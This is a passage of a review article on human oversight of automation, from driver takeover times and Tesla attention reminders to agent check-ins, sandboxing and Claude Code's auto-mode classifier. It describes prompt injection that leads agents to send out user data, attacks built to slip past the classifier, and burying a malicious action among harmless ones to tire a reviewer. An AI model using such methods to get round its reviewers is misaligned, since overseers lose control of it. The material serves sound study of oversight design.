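Some of these drivers probably took control before they knew how fast they were going or what was behind them. People who drive the whole way also take time to check their mirrors after a warning, and Kuehn and colleagues' figure of up to 5 seconds is the extra delay compared with them. A glance at the mirror also doesn't prove that the driver took in what was there.

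Drivers who had been watching the road were much faster, and about 90% of them had their hands on the wheel after 2.5 seconds. The slowest people still hadn't taken over after 10 seconds, at which point the car stopped by itself.

Kuehn and colleagues conclude that drivers need more than eight seconds for at least 90% of them to react correctly. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 267 metres in eight seconds. A failure rate of one in ten would still be far too high on a real motorway, so they also want the car to keep driving until the driver has clearly taken over, and to bring itself to safety if the driver doesn't.

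### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used simulators. They reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds.

That figure makes drivers look faster than they are, because the reported averages leave out people who never responded. Crashes also depend mainly on the slowest drivers, whose response times are hard to infer from an average. But Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably makes the slowest drivers even slower.

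Many of these experiments put drivers under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied less urgent handovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system, and to take control when the car prompted them. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

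These drivers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, so the requests were hardly a surprise. Someone who has had nothing to do for an hour might take longer to respond. Stanton advises designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the average.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, then compared the simulator results with those of 12 other people who drove a Tesla Model S on a public motorway. The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, and the slowest times were 25.75 and 15.41 seconds. Real traffic may well have made people quicker, but taking over was also easier in the Tesla. Its drivers could take over by touching the brake, while drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a screen. The motorway drivers also had extra training and a safety driver beside them.

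### What makes drivers slower?

To find out what affects takeover time, Zhang and colleagues looked at studies that compared two conditions directly. The table shows the average difference each factor made.

| Factor | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Phone or other device in the hand | +1.33 seconds |
| Visual task with nothing in the hand | +0.29 seconds |
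| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The results in the last two rows each come from five or fewer studies. They fit what researchers know about attention, since a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a symbol on the dashboard. But when a request included a sound or a vibration, its exact form made little difference.

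Holding a device slowed people far more than a visual task alone did. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. For someone at a computer, the equivalent might be finding the right window and button.

Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more time. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. In another, they had to brake when a red stop sign appeared and did so in 0.87 seconds. Drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a slower takeover isn't necessarily worse. Some studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

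Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which the effects multiply. It starts from a takeover time of 2.15 seconds, for an urgent request with a sound, when the driver is doing a visual task with nothing in their hands. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26, leaving out the sound multiplies it by 1.24, and low urgency multiplies it by 1.59. With all three,

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.24 × 1.59 ≈ 5.3 seconds

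This roughly describes someone scrolling on their phone when a silent icon appears for something that doesn't seem urgent. The effects may not combine this simply, but the estimate shows how much an unfavourable combination could shift the average.

### Do drivers learn to satisfy the reminder without watching the road?

Tesla's Autopilot is *partial automation*, which means that it steers and controls the speed but the driver has to keep watching the road. If the driver seems to have stopped watching, the car issues *attention reminders*. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues recorded how 14 people who had never used such a system responded to these reminders over a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by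 American car insurers.

These cars measured attention by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel, and didn't use their cameras to check where the driver was looking. The reminder began silently, with a small icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the trip (a *lockout*).

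Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, of which 98% ended at the silent first stage. The table shows how their behaviour changed, with rates and times estimated from the researchers' statistical models.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
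| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

The drivers therefore triggered more reminders but let fewer of them escalate. They didn't get slower at putting a hand back on the wheel, even after hundreds of reminders in some cases. Ignoring a reminder led to a loud tone and eventually a lockout, which may explain why the drivers didn't become habituated to it.

Less encouragingly, the drivers took both hands off the wheel soon after the reminder ended in 37% of cases, on average within 1.6 seconds. By the fourth week, they did this about a second sooner than in the first, and they seem to have learned how much the car would allow.

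Drivers could also satisfy the reminder without looking at the road. They usually responded by nudging the wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or another part of the body. The first-stage reminder drew their eyes away from the road because it appeared on the central screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before it, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking at neither the road nor the screen rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks.

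In 52% of first-stage cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began. A resting hand may not produce enough force for the sensor to register, so these drivers could reasonably have concluded that the reminder was about nudging the wheel and had little to do with paying attention.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but 12 of the 16 lockouts happened to one driver, so the trend mostly reflects that driver's behavior. Mueller and colleagues take the decline as evidence that losing Autopilot deters misuse, which seems plausible. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during at least one of those trips, so they may not have seen or understood the lockout message.

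The study had no comparison group without reminders, so the drivers might have paid less attention over time because they had come to trust Autopilot. They were also new to the car. The researchers couldn't tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage cases. They analysed only the time around each reminder, so the results don't show how well drivers paid attention over a whole trip.

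Other drivers also became less attentive with Volvo's system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later study of the same system, in which one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it.

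Mueller and colleagues report that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was collecting data on how such safeguards work in real traffic. The agency's official guidance on designing these interfaces was almost a decade out of date.

### Do these findings apply to software agents?

Some of these findings probably apply to AI agents. For example, a sound can reach a user who is looking at another window, and people who have answered one alert will probably answer the next one faster. Users might also learn to satisfy an attention check, as the Tesla drivers did. If an agent asks "Are you still watching?" every ten minutes, a click shows only that someone was present.

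People probably take longer to respond to an agent than drivers took to take over the car. In the experiments, drivers sat at the controls and used a skill they had practised for years. Someone using an agent may be away from their desk when the alert appears. Even at the desk, they have to read what the agent is doing and decide whether it is wrong, which can take much longer than seeing a crashed car ahead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about four minutes.

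Most AI agents can safely stop where they are and wait for a person to respond, whereas a car on a motorway has to keep driving while it waits for the driver. The United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems normally require the car to wait at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it starts an emergency manoeuvre of its own. With agents, a person's slow response matters mainly if the agent keeps working after raising an alert.

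### How many actions get through before the stop?

Imagine an agent that takes 4 seconds over each action. It shows a warning just as it starts a new one, but doesn't halt. The user needs 3 seconds to notice the warning, 7 to understand it, and 2 to find the stop button and press it. In those 12 seconds, the agent completes

12 ÷ 4 = 3 more actions

An agent can email a customer list to a stranger before the user stops it, even if the user does everything right. A faster agent makes the problem worse. At half a second per action, it would complete 24 actions in the 12 seconds before the user stopped it.

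The average is misleading here too. Suppose nine users out of ten stop the 4-second agent after 8 seconds, and the tenth takes 48 seconds. The average response is

(9 × 8 + 48) ÷ 10 = 12 seconds

and the average number of completed actions is still three. But the slow user lets 12 actions through, while the others let through two each. If the fifth action is the harmful one, a designer who looks only at the average would expect the user to stop the agent in time, and one user in ten wouldn't.

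Users can reduce the number of actions an agent completes by pausing it before working out what the warning means. Noticing the warning and pressing the button takes 3 + 2 = 5 seconds. If the pause takes effect immediately, the agent is idle during the 7 seconds the user needs to understand the warning, so it completes one action instead of three.

### Asking people to take a break

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) announced that ChatGPT would show break reminders during long sessions. The example reminder reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

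Neither label offers to end the session. Someone who clicks "This was helpful" could close the window or keep typing, so counting clicks wouldn't show how many people took a break. OpenAI doesn't say how many did, so its announcement isn't evidence that the reminder works. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists the reminders alongside expanded access to crisis hotlines, which makes it more important to know whether the reminders have any effect.

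OpenAI plans to adjust when and how the reminders appear so that they "feel natural and helpful", which is a different goal from getting people to stop. People may not act on a reminder they don't mind. In the HAT-Lab experiment, people who missed the problem found the interrupting alert more pleasant than those who sensed it did.

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The draft of China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Both base the reminder on elapsed time, so it may interrupt a useful conversation or arrive long after the user should have gone to bed.

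Gambling sites and screen-time apps use similar pop-ups, but even good results there might not carry over to chatbots, because a gambler who is losing money has a reason to stop that someone enjoying a conversation doesn't. The Tesla drivers are a useful comparison because their reminder, like a chatbot's, asked them to give up something they apparently wanted to do. They obeyed it quickly and then often went back to what they had been doing. But they faced a lockout if they ignored the reminder, while someone who clicks "Keep chatting" faces no penalty.

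To find out whether break reminders work, a company could randomly show them to some users and not to others. Suppose that 230 of 1,000 people who get a reminder after an hour leave within ten minutes, and 200 of 1,000 people without a reminder leave during the same ten minutes. The reminder would then have gotten only about 30 people in 1,000 to stop. The company would also have to check how many came back five minutes later.

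## Would fewer and better-timed pauses work better?

If users approve requests without reading them, designers can ask less often or ask when people are more likely to read. They can also stop asking and use software to do the checking, as Anthropic has mostly done in Claude Code.

### Choosing the moment

McFarlane (1999) describes four ways to time a computer's interruptions. An *immediate* interruption arrives as soon as there is something to report. In a *negotiated* one, the computer announces that it has a message and the person chooses when to deal with it. A *mediated* interruption goes through software that estimates when the person is free, and a *scheduled* one comes at a set time, such as on the hour. *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1998) reports an experiment with 36 people that pointed to trade-offs among the methods.

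For an AI agent, the trade-off depends mostly on whether the agent has halted. If it has, letting the user choose when to deal with the message (a negotiated interruption) has little downside, but an agent that is still working can do damage while the user puts the message off.

Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey studied *breakpoints*, the moments between subtasks, such as after sending one email and before opening another. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (2008), they found that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were delayed until a breakpoint than when they arrived immediately.

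The same seems to hold for security messages. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, studied messages that arrive while someone is busy. They blame people's disregard of these messages on *dual-task interference*, the loss of performance when the brain handles two tasks at once. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, people paid the most attention to a message that appeared after a video, while a page was loading or after they had finished interacting with a website. Threatpost quotes the researchers as concluding that the timing of an interruption "substantially impacts alert disregard".

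Good timing is harder with an agent because the agent and the user are each working on a task with its own breakpoints. An agent that has just finished a plan is at a natural place to stop, but the user may be in the middle of a sentence. The agent could halt at its own breakpoint and hold the question until the user reaches one. This would work only for requests that can wait, and the software would have to guess when the user is free.

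### How often should an agent check in?

If an agent asks the user to check its work after every step, the user might as well do the task alone, but if it asks only at the end, a mistake in the second step can ruin the next twenty. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

They first watched eight people use three different agents. After a run, people usually checked the final result. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that step. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

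The model adds up the time for each of these activities. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the agent will next ask for confirmation after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × R(j) + sum over m of P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

*Confirm* is the time to judge whether the result at step j is right. If it is, the remaining time is R(j), the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The first mistake could be at any step m from i + 1 to j, so the sum covers each of these steps. *Diagnose* is the time to inspect every step from i + 1 to m, *correct* is the time to explain the fix, and *redo* is the time the agent needs to repeat steps m to j. The user can then be sure only of the steps before m, so the remaining time is R(m − 1).

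Suppose an agent gets each of a task's two steps right 80% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step 10, explaining a fix 20, and redoing a step 60. The formula omits the agent's first run because it takes equally long under any schedule.

The calculation starts at the end. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the expected time for the second is

R(1) = 10 + 0.2 × (10 + 20 + 60 + R(1))

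R(1) is on both sides because the agent could get the step wrong again. Solving the equation gives 28 ÷ 0.8 = 35 seconds. If the user checks after each step, the expected time T for the whole task is

T = 10 + 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × (10 + 20 + 60 + T)

which gives 70 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, a mistake in the first step forces the agent to redo both steps, so

T = 10 + 0.2 × (10 + 20 + 120 + T) + 0.16 × (20 + 20 + 60 + 35)

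which gives 77 seconds. The 0.16 is the chance that the first step is right and the second is wrong. Checking after each step is therefore slightly better. But if the agent got each step right 95% of the time, it would take about 31 seconds, compared with 24 for a single check at the end. The more reliable the agent, the fewer checks are worth making.

All this assumes that a check catches any mistake that is there. In the study of eight people, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they had nothing else to do. In the example, the early check is worthwhile mainly because one time in five it saves the 60 seconds of redoing the second step, or 12 seconds on average. If the user caught only half of the early mistakes, the average saving would be 6 seconds, which is less than the 10 seconds the check takes.

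### Testing the model on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They supervised each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 seconds without them, a reduction of 13.54%. With intermediate checks, people spent more time confirming but less time looking for mistakes and waiting for the agent to redo steps. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because there were fewer steps to think about. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 7 preferred to check at the end.

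Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The agent made a mistake in every run used in this comparison. Each person also did one run without a mistake, but only to keep them from expecting a mistake every time. With the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only take up time in those runs. If the checks added 4.5% there too, the average saving would fall to roughly 8%.

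On the other hand, the study may have included too few early mistakes. An image-editing run had 12 steps with a 9% chance of error in each, so when a run goes wrong, the first mistake is in the first four steps about 46% of the time. If Zhou and colleagues placed only a third of the mistakes there, they underestimated the benefit for that task.

The study did not test evenly spaced checks or a check after every step. The results therefore show that some intermediate checks are better than none when the agent makes a mistake, but they do not show that the formula finds the best places for them.

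The time saved also differs somewhat from what a user would save outside the study, because participants had to sit through the agent's own work, which took up 78% of an average task. Someone who writes emails while the agent works might prefer one long check to four short ones, because each check would interrupt them. The model leaves out the effort of switching back and the harm from mistakes that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

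### Pausing for a real choice

An agent can also pause when it finds a decision that only the user can make. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent for blind and low-vision people, who often use screen readers that read web pages aloud. An agent can spare them from working through a confusing page, but it can also make choices without their knowledge.

They first had four blind and low-vision people use an ordinary web agent for a week. The participants gave it 604 tasks, of which 576 were possible on the website they were using. One person asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours cost the same, and the agent chose one without mentioning the others, although some had better ratings. About 13% of the possible tasks had several suitable options like this. Another 19% lacked details the agent needed.

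At each step, Morae generates questions about what the user might want and tries to answer them from the request, the page and its earlier actions. If it can't answer an important one, it stops and shows a small form that works with a screen reader, such as one listing the flavours and their ratings. In a study, 10 blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks and made choices closer to their preferences with Morae than with other agents, including OpenAI's Operator.

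The study had only 10 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But Morae's questions have an advantage over ordinary approval requests, because a user can't answer "Which flavour?" with just "yes". A user can still pick the first item on the list without thinking. The approach may also help sighted people, since some people who watched an agent shop in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* never saw the products it passed over.

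Morae is much less suited to stopping dangerous actions. It pauses when it detects that the user's intention is unclear. An agent that misinterprets a request as an instruction to delete an old folder would detect no ambiguity and would carry on.

### Where developers want agents to check in

Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers when they wanted a coding agent to stop and check in. The most common answers included stopping before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and stopping when the instructions were ambiguous (57%).

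They also asked why developers stepped in themselves. The main reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than it was asked to (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These developers seem to want pauses mainly to keep the work on track, whereas permission prompts mostly cover individual commands.

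Developers often wanted pauses that matched the problems they had reported. Among those who had intervened because an agent took too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it exceeded the time or cost they expected, compared with 20% of the others. Wu and colleagues found no such match for risky commands, perhaps because few of the developers had caught an agent running one.

A single schedule is unlikely to suit everyone. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2%. In a smaller survey of 21 software engineers (Shukla, Feng and Wang's *Hedwig*, 2026), 11 preferred check-ins at milestones and 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

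But people who want a pause may not use it well. Many developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often approved actions without looking closely. Those who gave agents more freedom tended to do this more often, so they didn't seem to make up for fewer checks by checking more carefully. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show which lines changed, were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without a close look. This may be because diffs give people something concrete to examine, or because careful people are more likely to open them.

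An agent could also learn each person's preferences. Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that asks less often about a part of a project after the user has approved several changes there, and more often after refusals. They tested it on invented users whose past decisions they had written. For a cautious user, another language model judged that 4 of 11 actions needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in the form of written rules, asked about only two of the four.

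The danger is that Hedwig learns from approvals even when nobody has read the request. A user who clicks "yes" 20 times without looking would teach it to stop asking, just as a careful user who read and approved 20 harmless requests would. Because the users were invented, we can't tell how often this would happen with real ones.

### Can extra requests make people miss more?

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer judges every request correctly up to a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, that chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th on.

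Turan applied this to 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them chosen to be difficult. When the reviewer had to judge every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when software approved the actions that looked less risky and sent the reviewer the other 64%. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's tendency to miss more when judging many actions by burying one malicious action in a stream of harmless ones. When the software sent the reviewer most routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time.

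These results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. The simulation doesn't show that real reviewers have a capacity of 25 or that they start out perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so they started below the level where Turan's simulated reviewer ends up. The simulation does show that an extra request has a downside if it leaves less attention for the next one, but measuring how much less would take experiments with people.

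Agreeing on which requests to drop is also hard. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labeled 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. Real people may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers did.

### Boundaries instead of prompts

*Sandboxing* means running a program inside limits it can't cross. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works in Claude Code. The agent can change files in the current project folder but not elsewhere, and it can connect only to approved internet addresses. It can run commands within these limits without asking. If it tries to go beyond them, the user gets a request to allow it.

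The agent needs both limits. If it could connect to any address, someone who tricked it with hidden instructions could have it send out the user's passwords. If it could change any file, it might be able to break out of the sandbox and then connect to anything.

The operating system enforces the limits, including on any program that a command starts. For example, if the script in a request to run `python3 setup.py` would delete the home directory, the sandbox blocks the deletion even if nobody has read the code.

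Anthropic says that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its own internal use. The company doesn't report how much harm occurred with and without the sandbox, so the figure doesn't show whether the reduction was safe. Its engineers may also do different work from other users.

Suppose one prompt in 200 was dangerous before the sandbox. If the sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, all of them harmless, one of the remaining 32 is dangerous. People might read 32 prompts more carefully than 200, but the evidence for this is weak, and fewer prompts didn't make people stricter in Yan's experiment. The sandbox probably protects people much more by blocking actions than by improving their attention.

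Limiting what an agent can do doesn't block harm within those limits. An agent allowed to edit a project can also delete all of it, or send private code to an approved address. When the agent asks to go beyond its limits, the user can still click "yes" without reading the request.

### Automated review and the flagged sessions

Auto mode's classifier makes most of the remaining decisions instead of the user. In October 2026, two months after making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced that it would soon do the same in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. This would bring auto mode to many people who don't write code.

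Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, severe unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic takes this as one sign that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

The percentages don't establish this, because they leave out how many sessions were flagged in each mode. With invented totals, the same percentages could hide the opposite result:

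| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with severe unrequested harm | 63 | 96 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.096% |

In this example, auto mode looks better among flagged sessions but causes more harm overall. This could happen if the safety systems flagged many harmless auto mode sessions, for instance because the classifier had blocked something in them. If they flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, the true difference would be larger than in Anthropic's figures.

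Users also chose the mode themselves, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic recommends that people personally review actions for high-stakes changes to live systems that customers use. Anyone who followed similar advice in May would have used manual approval where mistakes do the most damage. Deleting rows from a live database is the kind of harm that counted as severe, so manual sessions could look worse even if people reviewed them carefully. Manual sessions could instead look better if cautious users preferred manual approval and gave their agents safer work.

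The sessions also came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic found the same pattern at every level of severity it checked, so the result is less likely to depend on its threshold for severe harm. That check doesn't address any bias from including only those accounts.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. It is better evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers more often than a busy person does, but it provides little information about how much harm each mode allows in ordinary work.

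### The dangers that still get through

Willison accepts the case against constant approval requests, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Whether 11% is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts. Testers let through nearly eight times as many commands as the classifier, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to do the same damage. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, but Anthropic says that users who adopted it on business plans submit only about 25% more code changes. This comparison assumes that people working on their own projects are as careless as the testers.

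Willison worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios, each tried 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

This result is weaker evidence about auto mode than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all of these attacks without it, leaving the classifier hardly anything to catch. With auto mode off and permission checks disabled, the attacks had an average success rate of only 0.09%, which amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers 720 attempts on each of three models. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

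Willison also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using another package that secretly sends out the user's data. Bringing back manual prompts probably wouldn't help, because each step looks like normal work and a person would likely approve it too. Willison wants to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, which is closer to sandboxing than to manual or automatic review.

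Wang and colleagues make a stronger case for keeping people involved. They argue that a model has to guess what the user wants from an often vague request, while the user knows. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. These are good reasons to let users set limits and answer questions about their goals, but weaker reasons to ask about every command, because a user who doesn't read the approval request adds no information about what they want.

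As further evidence, they note that none of the 21 systems they examined up to April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic's change in August weakens that point, although auto mode still returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

### Making people think before they approve

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that designers should make agents that keep their overseers engaged. People who rarely have to intervene lose practice and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are less prepared when they do have to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

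Their proposals include *strategic friction*, which requires people to do some mental work before or during the agent's task. For example, they might have to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or state an assumption their approval rests on. Someone who has written down which folder they expect the agent to delete should find it easier to notice when it names a different one, much as pilots catch a wrong altimeter setting because they expected another.

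The paper reviews earlier research but doesn't test these ideas on people who supervise agents. Some older results give reason to doubt them. An extra click did little to stop Firefox users from bypassing a warning, and making people slow down didn't help them find rare targets. Writing down an expectation may work better because it takes more thought than clicking. But people who have to explain their approval 50 times a day will probably start typing the same stock answer each time.

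Asking a question before every approval also takes time. At 20 seconds each, 100 questions would add 33 minutes, while asking only before the two actions in a hundred that can't be undone would add 40 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, which gives companies a reason to leave the questions out.

They don't defend constant prompts, however. They also recommend limiting what agents may do without approval, grouping related changes so that people can review them together, and having software check whatever doesn't need human judgement. These measures could all be used with a sandbox and even with a classifier. They disagree with Anthropic mostly about what happens to the people who no longer have to check.

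Mitchell and colleagues worry that companies may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent could learn to sound confident instead of being right. They present this as a risk and don't report a case of it.

Their other concern is the loss of skill. Much of the evidence they cite comes from people who used AI for other work, such as writing essays, so it only indirectly supports a claim about supervising agents. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them gets little practice anyway, so removing those prompts may not weaken their skills much. But when auto mode does return a decision to the user, someone who has reviewed nothing all afternoon has to work out what the agent is trying to do and whether to allow it.
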